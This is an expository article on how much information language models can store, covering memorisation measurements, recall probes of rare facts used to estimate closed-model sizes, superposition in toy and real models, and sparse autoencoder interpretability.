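If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model under test, the tested model holds at least 50 bits about that particular passage. If the tested model needs 210 bits, the reference model is the better of the two and the count is zero. A correct answer to a sum adds little or nothing to the count if the reference model can do arithmetic. Morris and colleagues call the tested model's knowledge of text in general generalisation, or intended memorisation.

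The split depends on the choice of reference model. A weak reference model would make ordinary knowledge look like memorisation. The study's reference was a large model trained on much more text, including the passages under test. If the reference model had memorised some of those passages, the method would undercount what the smaller model had memorised.

Morris and colleagues trained models of several sizes on deduplicated web text. With small datasets, unintended memorisation grew as they added text. Once the information in the text exceeded a model's capacity, unintended memorisation began to fall, predictions on new text improved, and double descent began. They suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to store what the passages have in common.

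Models trained on enough text could still complete some training passages word for word, but no more often than passages they had never seen. Reproducing a passage therefore does not prove that a model memorised it. In another test, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 171 million short sequences, which left room for about 33 bits per sequence. They then used the model's loss to predict whether a given sequence had been in the training data. This method scored 55%, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

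### What an 8-billion-weight model can hold

At 3.6 bits per weight, the capacity of Llama 3 8B is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

or 2 gigabytes at Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Its training text had 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 32 terabytes at 17 bits each. Good compression would shrink this a great deal. At 3.6 bits per token, the rough figure for a much smaller language model, it would come to about 6.8 terabytes, in line with the 7 that Morris and colleagues give. (It is a coincidence that the two figures of 3.6 match.) The model could hold about one part in 1,900 of that.

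Llama 3 8B therefore cannot have memorised all its training text. It has room for about an eighth of a bit per 64-token stretch, compared with 33 bits in the experiment where Morris and colleagues could barely detect which sequences their model had seen. But this is only an average, and the model could store some passages in full. If it stored nothing else, its 3.6 gigabytes of capacity would hold about 8 billion tokens word for word, or tens of thousands of books. That is plenty of room for passages that appear repeatedly in the training data.

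The calculation gives an upper limit on storage, measured by training small networks for a very long time on data that has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. It doesn't show that the model is full, because training may not use all the capacity even when there is far more text than would fit.

Morris and colleagues trained a small model on 8 million random sequences, roughly 200 times what it could hold, repeating each one about 250 times. It stored only about 55% as many bits as the same model did from smaller datasets, though the researchers expected it to store more with further training. Tan and colleagues found a larger drop with adapters. An adapter that stored about half of 3,200 random sequences stored nothing measurable when they gave it 6,400.

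Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect when they mixed useful biographies with worthless text. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, and 100 appearances of each useful fact, the network stored one-twentieth as much useful material as it did without the junk. When they put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, the loss shrank from 20-fold to twofold, so the network evidently had room for ten times as many useful facts as it first stored. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss was only 1.3-fold even without the marker, so the junk seems mostly to have slowed learning.

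Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per weight, it could have held more than 4 million bits. It learned to add more accurately, but stored only about 193 bits specific to the problems it had trained on. When they trained it by reinforcement learning instead, rewarding correct answers rather than showing them, it reached the same accuracy while storing about 57 such bits. These figures exclude whatever the adapter learned about addition in general.

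Pre-training on varied text must fill much more of a model's capacity than fine-tuning on sums does, and if the text has a long tail of rare facts, the model would keep benefiting from storing more of them. But nobody has measured how close a large language model comes to its limit. That would require counting the bits it uses to store general knowledge, and there is no known true distribution of text to compare the model with.

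### Generalising with room to spare

Morris and colleagues' explanation of generalisation suggests an indirect test. If networks generalise because they have run out of room to memorise, then a network that generalises well is probably full. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) examines this in small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number. On this task some networks grok, meaning they find the general rule only long after memorising the training answers.

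They first measured capacity with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight, which again shows how much the figure depends on the set-up. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits if treated as random, so a network needs about 55,000 weights to memorise them. Across the primes they tested, many networks with well over the capacity needed to memorise learned the general rule straight away instead of memorising the answers first.

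Learning speed predicted the delay better than capacity did. Song and Ye measured how long each network took to learn the rule and to memorise the same amount of random information. Grokking began at about the size where memorising became as fast as generalising. Across ten primes, the predicted sizes were in almost exactly the right order but typically about 48% too high.

A network memorises slowly when it has little spare capacity. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, it takes about 37 passes through the data to memorise labels that fill a tenth of a network's capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise labels that fill half. This helps explain why measured capacity depends so heavily on training time. It also explains why small networks tend to learn the rule before they memorise the answers, even when they have enough capacity to memorise them.

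Unlike text, modular division has one compact rule that covers every case, so the balance between the two speeds may be quite different in a language model. But these networks generalised with capacity left over, so good performance on new data does not by itself show that a network is full.

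## What deployed models recall of rare facts

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model on data of known information content, but they can ask it questions. The most useful questions for measuring storage have answers that nobody could work out, such as the year a provincial museum opened. A model that reliably gets the year right without looking it up must have stored it. Sums are less useful because a model that has learned to add can answer them for numbers it has never seen.

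In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, later revised), Bojie Li calls rare facts, such as the year an obscure museum opened, incompressible. Opening years are slightly compressible in practice, because most institutions opened within the last few centuries. Picking one of about 500 plausible years still takes about 9 bits, or two to five weights at the laboratory estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight. Even a small model could therefore store the answers to a whole test if it did not also have to store everything else it learned. The test works as a sample, because a model that can date one obscure museum has probably stored many other similarly obscure facts.

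### Recall, repetition and size

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that larger models recall more rare facts. For each trivia question in their tests, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, got 25% of the answers right when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. To test whether the documents were the cause, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

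For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy across the BLOOM family rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). These models learned from the same dataset, so this is fairly direct evidence that limited capacity restricted their recall of rare facts. Accuracy rose so slowly, though, that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on such questions.

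Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked each one to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the works existed and were relevant. For 16 ordinary models, in which every weight is active, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In this formula, ten times as many weights help as much as a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. Larger models also recalled less famous works. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion weights, as we would expect if extra weights let a model store rarer facts.

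### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One of the easiest asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, ends. Li sorted the questions with six "landmark" models of increasing ability. A question went into the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model could answer it and the third could not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong.

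In the revised version, the fit for 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, is

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of weights in billions. It predicts 39% for a model with 8 billion weights and 54% for one ten times larger. The R² is 0.910. In the easiest tier, a tenfold increase in size added only 7 percentage points, because even small models did well, while in the fourth tier it added 30.

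The sorting itself produces some of this trend. Li also discarded questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong. But only five of the 93 models were landmarks, and the others follow the line too. When Li estimated each model's size from a line fitted to the other 92, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size.

### Total and active weights

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights, the active ones, for each token. Among 41 such models, the total number of weights predicted recall better than the number of active weights did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This is what we would expect if different experts store different facts.

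Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan rechecked the original version of Li's study and pointed out that most of the models had similar numbers of active weights, which by itself lowers R². The typical error in predicting size differed much less than R² did, at a factor of 1.49 for total weights and 1.69 for active weights.

*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. Models trained with more experts were better at memorising a phone book, but not consistently better at finding the shortest path through an unfamiliar network of points. The number of active weights predicted performance on the path task better than the number of experts did.

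A model's total number of weights is still only a rough guide to its recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that mixture-of-experts models score 2 to 4 percentage points higher than ordinary models with the same total, whereas Smith and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models did worse.

### The Densing Law

While recall has depended heavily on size, general ability per weight has risen quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures this as "capability density", the estimated number of weights a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores, divided by the number the given model has. A model with 2 billion weights that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's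 team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives a later figure of 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025.

Longer training may account for part of this increase. The calculation assumes that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so any gain from the extra text raises the estimate for a small model trained on 15 trillion.

If the Densing Law held for rare facts, a model of fixed size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year on Li's test. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 4. This rules out the Densing Law for these questions, but not slower progress. Based on the fitted slope of score against model size, a gain of 1.6 points is equivalent to having 27% more weights, and a gain of 4 points to having about 85% more.

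Li also compared the published scores of open models on other tests. The last column shows how many percentage points scores rose each month for models of the same size.

| Test | Models | R² with log of size | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
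| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Li's test | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but facts cannot. A single procedure can add any two numbers, so a better design or training method can fit addition into fewer weights, as the contest to build tiny adders showed. No procedure generates a list of unrelated dates, so a model has to store each one. The table fits this explanation, although the SimpleQA result comes from only ten models.

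If newer models need fewer weights for skills, they should have more room for facts, yet recall at a fixed size has not generally risen. Perhaps skills never took up much space, or newer models use the freed space for knowledge that Li's questions don't test. The flat trend also has exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which recalled more facts than its much larger predecessor.

### Estimating the size of closed models

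Many leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, and Li used the fitted line in reverse to estimate them. In the revised version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, so

log₁₀ N = (82.6 − 24.2) / 15.9 = 3.67

which gives about 4.7 trillion weights. Each extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, so small changes in the scoring can have a large effect.

The original estimate was about 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring subtracted one point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. The paper stated that a tier's score could be negative, but Sturgeon and Chan found that the code replaced negative scores with zero. If a small model got 10 of 200 hard questions right, got 150 wrong and declined 40, its score should be (10 − 150)/200, or −0.7, but the code would record 0. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more often. The fitted line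 was therefore too flat, so it converted high scores into sizes that were too large.

Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Many of these asked about a researcher who shared a name with another. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion weights, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They did not consider this estimate reliable either.

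The relation between score and log size held, though correcting the negative scores lowered its R² from 0.917 to 0.815. Scores still showed no clear gain over time in any variant tested.

Li replied that AI agents had produced the study in about four days, as a test of what they could do, and that nobody had reviewed it before publication. Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 12 combinations of scoring rules and comparison models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion weights. Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised study removes 89 doubtful questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, so no score can be negative. Its interval for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion weights.

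Even that interval may be too narrow. The largest model in the fit has 1.6 trillion weights, so the estimate depends on the line continuing well beyond the data. Differences in training also shift models off the line. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further scored like a model with 490 billion weights, while Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion.

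Dropping the penalty also means that a model gets the same score for declining to answer as for not knowing. In the fifth tier, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Sonnet 4's overall accuracy was 21.5 percentage points lower, which on the fitted line corresponds to a model more than 20 times smaller. It is much more likely that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 to be more cautious.

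*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure questions. It calculates a model's minimum size from how often the model can supply the next word in 37 texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The minimum is 111 billion weights for GPT-5.4 and 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are consistent with Li's estimates of 1.1 and 1.6 trillion but provide little support for them. For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the minimum ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total.

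### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model may answer wrongly even when its weights store the fact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17.3 percentage points higher on Li's test when it could reason before answering. On the fitted line, that gain makes the model look 12 times larger, although its weights were the same.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For instance, a model might know where the band Oasis played its first show but be unable to name the band that played its first show at that club.

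GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but when they didn't reason first, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63% from the least-viewed pages and 85% from the most-viewed.

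Small models more often lacked the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. Low scores are therefore better evidence of missing facts in small models than in the largest ones. But the largest models could still lack many rarer facts, because even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages may be less obscure than Li's hardest questions.

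Even when a model never stored a fact, the reason may not be lack of room. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored about half as much when they saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Many of the facts in these tests probably appear far less often than that. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's test, models correctly answered 73% of the questions about names but 47% of those about founding years, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

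Larger models may also need fewer repetitions to learn a fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that models with 7 billion weights acquire facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. Recall could therefore improve with size even if the smaller models still had unused capacity. A developer could test this by retraining a model with extra copies of some rare facts. If the retrained model learned them without losing others, the original model had room for them.

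## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Recall tests examine only a model's outputs, but researchers can also study its internal representations. If training pushes a language model to use all its capacity, as is assumed in the capacity argument from scaling laws, those representations should be crowded. The best-known form of crowding is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

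At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 2 7B the list has 4,096 numbers, so it is a vector in a space with 4,096 dimensions, which is called the model's width. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Researchers usually assume that a network represents each feature as a fixed direction in this space, and that a token's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

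A later layer can read a feature by taking the overlap (the dot product) between the activations and that feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, the other features contribute nothing to the reading. Otherwise they add to it or subtract from it, and this unwanted effect is called interference.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared overlaps between an arrow of length 1 and d perpendicular axes sum to 1, so they average 1/d. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions therefore have a typical overlap of 1/64, which puts them about 1 degree from perpendicular.

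A standard bound implies that about 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions can have pairwise overlaps below 0.1, which keeps every pair within 6 degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the dimensions squares the number of directions, to nearly 800 million.

Interference between features is easy to see in two dimensions, where at most two directions can be perpendicular. Suppose five features are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, projecting onto the five arrows gives readings of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Only the first should differ from zero. A ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes two of the errors. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reading before the ReLU removes the other two, and making the arrows slightly longer brings the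 correct reading back up to 1.

The correction works perfectly for one feature at full strength, but not for two at once:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither of the two features present appears in the readings, but a third, absent feature does. Weak signals also read too low. For example, a feature with strength 0.5 reads as 0.28.

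These errors matter little if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 2.3% of inputs. Keeping two features on perpendicular axes and dropping the other three would lose information in 14% of inputs. But if each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon is a poor choice.

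### Training a toy model on sparse features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training finds such arrangements. Their input x was a list of made-up feature values. Each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezed the list into fewer numbers, h, and then tried to reconstruct it:

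h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction, and the model uses the same directions to write features and to read them back. The learned biases b allow the kind of subtraction used in the pentagon. The loss was the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters chose.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A model without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it had no way to remove interference.

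*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a simpler case to show why sparsity matters. Two features share one dimension, and each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the model stores one feature and always predicts 0 for the other, the expected squared error is p. If it stores them in opposite directions, it reads both correctly unless both are 1, in which case they cancel out and both are read as 0, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error than dropping a feature whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, it reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

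Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. For feature i with direction wᵢ, the share is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a direction perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has ½, and each corner of a pentagon has ⅖. As *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains, the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so features compete for them.

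In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average share tended to stick at 1 and then at ½ as the features became sparser, rather than changing smoothly. Training moved between distinct arrangements, and some of the transitions were sharp.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly specific to their set-up, and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their model only has to copy its input, and they chose its features in advance.

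### Storing examples or storing features

Elhage and colleagues trained their model on unlimited fresh data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained it on limited datasets. Their inputs had 10,000 features, each present with probability 0.001, so a typical example contained about ten. The model had only two dimensions.

With a small dataset, the activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the feature directions showed no apparent pattern. The model had stored the examples in superposition and learned almost nothing that would help with new ones. With several thousand examples or more, it stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At dataset sizes in between, test loss showed the peak of double descent, although the data contained no deliberate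 noise.

This resembles Morris and colleagues' explanation for language models, in which a model that runs out of room for individual passages has to store what they have in common. But a test by Adam Jermyn, published alongside the work of Henighan and colleagues, points to another cause. Stronger weight decay didn't change when the switch came, though it should have brought it forward, by keeping the weights small, if the cause were a lack of room for examples. The switch came when each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, however common or rare the features were. Jermyn found a less tidy pattern in models with more dimensions, so this may be only part of the explanation.

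In another of Jermyn's runs, one example appeared five times among 30,000. The model gave that example its own direction and stored only four features alongside it. A large language model might similarly devote some capacity to a passage that recurs in its training text, though nobody has shown that the toy model's mechanism operates there.

### Width and prediction error

Interference could also help explain why larger models predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a similar toy model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The i-th most common feature appeared with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the frequencies more uneven. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay.

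With strong weight decay, the model stored about as many features as it had dimensions and ignored the rest. Its loss came from the ignored features, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues. For α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/d^(α−1).

With weak or negative weight decay, the model stored nearly all the features, and its loss came from interference between them. When one feature is present, it causes a squared error in the reading of another roughly equal to their squared overlap, which averages 1/d, where d is the model's width. The loss therefore fell as 1/d, and the exact frequencies of the features hardly mattered as long as they were fairly even. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) also states that the frequencies must be fairly even. When they were very uneven, the loss fell faster, roughly as 1/d^(2(α−1)).

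Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output layer, which has one row of weights per token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. They also fitted the models' losses with

L = C/d^a + a part that does not depend on size

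and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For the Chinchilla models, the number of weights grew as about d^2.52. Multiplying 2.52 by the corrected size exponent of 0.35 gives 0.88 ± 0.06. Doubling the width thus removes nearly half of the loss that depends on size, but requires almost six times as many weights.

The overlaps are weak evidence that training packs features efficiently. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so an untrained network could show the same pattern.

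The loss exponent is better evidence. Token frequencies follow a power law with α near 1. If the loss came from ignored features, it would then barely fall as width increases, whereas the interference account predicts roughly the exponent Liu and colleagues found. However, this comparison treats tokens as the features that matter, and a model presumably has many features that are not tokens.

Larger models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from the extra layers. Shi and colleagues note that the check covers only the output layer and does not identify any cause of the falling loss elsewhere in the network. A better test would be to change the overlaps while keeping width and depth fixed, and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

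### Computing new features

Representing features takes few dimensions, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "French recipe" from "recipe" and "in French". Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more resources than representing them.

The simplest version of their argument is a matter of counting. Suppose a network receives m features and must output them in a different order, and that suitable weights must exist for every possible order. There are m! orders, and each needs a different setting of the weights. The weights must therefore contain at least

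log₂(m!) ≈ m log₂ m − 1.44m bits

which is about 8,500 bits for 1,000 features. Adler and Shavit proved that the requirement grows in the same way, as m log m, when each output is true only if two chosen inputs are both true. It still does if the network may get some inputs wrong.

If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must also grow as m log m. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. With a fixed number of such layers, n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, ignoring constant factors. By contrast, the number of features n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m log m neurons and m(log m)² weights. Its basic version works when at most two input features are present at once.

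The limit is on the total number of bits, so it applies whether a developer deletes weights, rounds them, or trains a smaller student network. A network that can connect a million features in any order needs about 18.5 million bits, or 4.6 million weights at 4 bits each. If those weights were rounded to 2 bits, the network would need twice as many. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 28.8 billion bits in Llama 3 8B could specify the connections for at most about a billion features, or one for every eight weights. Nobody knows how close the model comes to that limit.

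A particular trained network may also be much more compressible than the theorem suggests. The bound applies to a design that must be able to produce any set of connections, whereas a trained network has to produce only one. If its connections follow a rule, a short description is enough. Reversing a list, for instance, takes the same brief instruction for a thousand features as for a billion. Shi and colleagues describe a network designed by Hänni and colleagues that combines every pair of inputs with fewer neurons than the bound would seem to allow. The two results are compatible because a network that computes all the pairs needs no bits to specify which ones. Before using the bound as a limit on pruning, someone would have to show that the features in a real model are connected in a largely irregular way.

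Training may not find an efficient network even when one exists. Shi and colleagues recount a series of experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. In the first, the trained network seemed to do better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. A later study traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task. When a third study removed the mixing, ordinary training with squared error produced a network that handled half the features and ignored the rest.

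The network did learn to share neurons among features when the loss function raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped represent 10 to 12 features. A shortage of neurons therefore made sharing possible, but the loss function determined whether it happened.

### How many directions a model could use

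The number of directions in a real model depends on how much overlap the model can tolerate. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates this tolerance from token embeddings, the rows of a model's embedding table. Most pairs of embeddings overlap only slightly, but related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" overlap more. Guha set the tolerance, ε, at the average overlap plus two standard deviations, which came to 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B.

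A standard formula for random directions then allows only about eight directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore used an optimiser to spread up to 32,000 directions as far apart as possible, and fitted new formulas to the results. The preferred formula, which has four fitted constants, gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. For the models with nearly perpendicular embeddings, most estimates were between about 100,000 and 100 billion.

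Guha warns against trusting the absolute numbers, and a simpler formula in the same work shows why:

number of directions = d · exp(dε²/1.293)

It also fits the optimised directions well, but for Llama 2 7B it gives 2.2 billion, more than 50 times the other estimate. Both formulas extrapolate far beyond the 32,000 directions in the experiments and are very sensitive to ε. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, increasing ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the preferred estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. The formulas also require every pair of directions to stay within this tolerance, whereas a few per cent of the token pairs used to set ε would normally exceed it.

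Even if many directions fit into a space, a network may be unable to read them when several features are present. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are spread as widely as possible, yet they cancel out completely if all three features are equally strong. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a layer's width must grow almost as fast as k² for a single linear map to read every combination of up to k features. More elaborate methods can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to k.

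Even so, these estimates make it unlikely that a model simply runs out of directions. If it is short of capacity, the more likely limits are how much interference it can tolerate and how many weights it has for computing with its features.

### From superposition back to scarcity

A network with many sparse features and few dimensions can lower its loss by letting features share dimensions, so scarcity predicts superposition. The reverse inference, from superposition to scarcity, is much weaker. It often starts from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features and are common in language models. *Superposition Without Compression* (Butterworth, 2025) objected to citing such neurons as proof that a network has too few parameters. It argued that only a tiny fraction of the weight settings with a low loss keep features separate, so training would usually produce neurons that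 mix features even in a network with spare capacity.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that Butterworth had equated superposition with polysemanticity, and Butterworth accepted the correction. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference in their survey with two neurons that each represent one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons become polysemantic. But there are still only two directions, and they are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

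The main point of Butterworth's note still holds after the correction. Only a few of the infinitely many rotations line up the features with individual neurons, and the rest mix them. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to produce the unmixed versions, but many parts of a transformer have no function that acts this way.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. Random starting weights leave some features most strongly connected to the same neuron, and regularisation or noise during training can then preserve this overlap.

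Features could share a neuron by chance even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 63 would share a neuron with another feature. With 1,000 neurons, about nine still would. Training might separate some of them, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Two features on the same neuron have overlapping directions, so overlap does not prove that a network has run out of dimensions. Stronger evidence would be a count of distinct, readable features that exceeds the number of dimensions.

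Even that would not show that a larger model would do noticeably better. In the example of two features in one dimension, the error is 2p². If each feature is present once in 1,000 inputs (p = 0.001), the error is two in a million, and a second dimension could remove at most that much. A model can therefore have genuine superposition and gain almost nothing from more width, though it might still be capacity-limited in the strict sense, since its error would fall slightly.

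Dimensions are also different from weights. Llama 2 7B has about 1.6 million weights for every dimension of its width. A shortage of dimensions doesn't imply that all those weights are in use.

### Sparse autoencoders

Counting the features in a real model requires a way to find them. The most popular tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

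z = ReLU(Eh + b)

h ≈ Dz

Training adjusts E, b and D to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is a unit, and the matching column of D is its direction. Researchers look at the texts that activate a unit most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common. If one unit responds mainly to legal terms, for example, researchers may conclude that the model has a feature for legal terms.

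Adler and Shavit cite a study that used sparse autoencoders to identify about 12 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Guha treats such results as direct evidence that features outnumber dimensions, but the number of units in a sparse autoencoder is not a reliable count of features. Researchers choose that number, and the autoencoder can split one of the model's features among several units.

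In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether interpretable units depend on what a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 units for every dimension of the model's activations, but only 32 units in total could be active at once.

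A separate language model read texts that activated each sampled unit and wrote an explanation of the unit. It then used the explanation to judge whether marks in other texts correctly showed where the unit was active. In the largest Pythia model, explanations for the trained and random versions scored about equally well. When the experimenters fed the trained model a fresh random input for each token, scores fell nearly to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models.

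In the later layers of the trained models, however, the units tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, most units responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Their result concerns the usual scores, which do not capture this difference.

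A random transformer can look interpretable because its input is already made of sparse features. Tens of thousands of tokens each have their own direction in a few thousand dimensions, and any one piece of text contains only a few of those tokens. If the activations are x = Dz, multiplying them by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations look sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

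Capacity is not necessarily scarce in a network that contains more token directions than dimensions, or from which a sparse autoencoder can extract units that look meaningful. Both are true of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so cannot have run short of room. Evidence of scarcity has to come from something that training added, and preferably from an experiment that relieves the supposed shortage.

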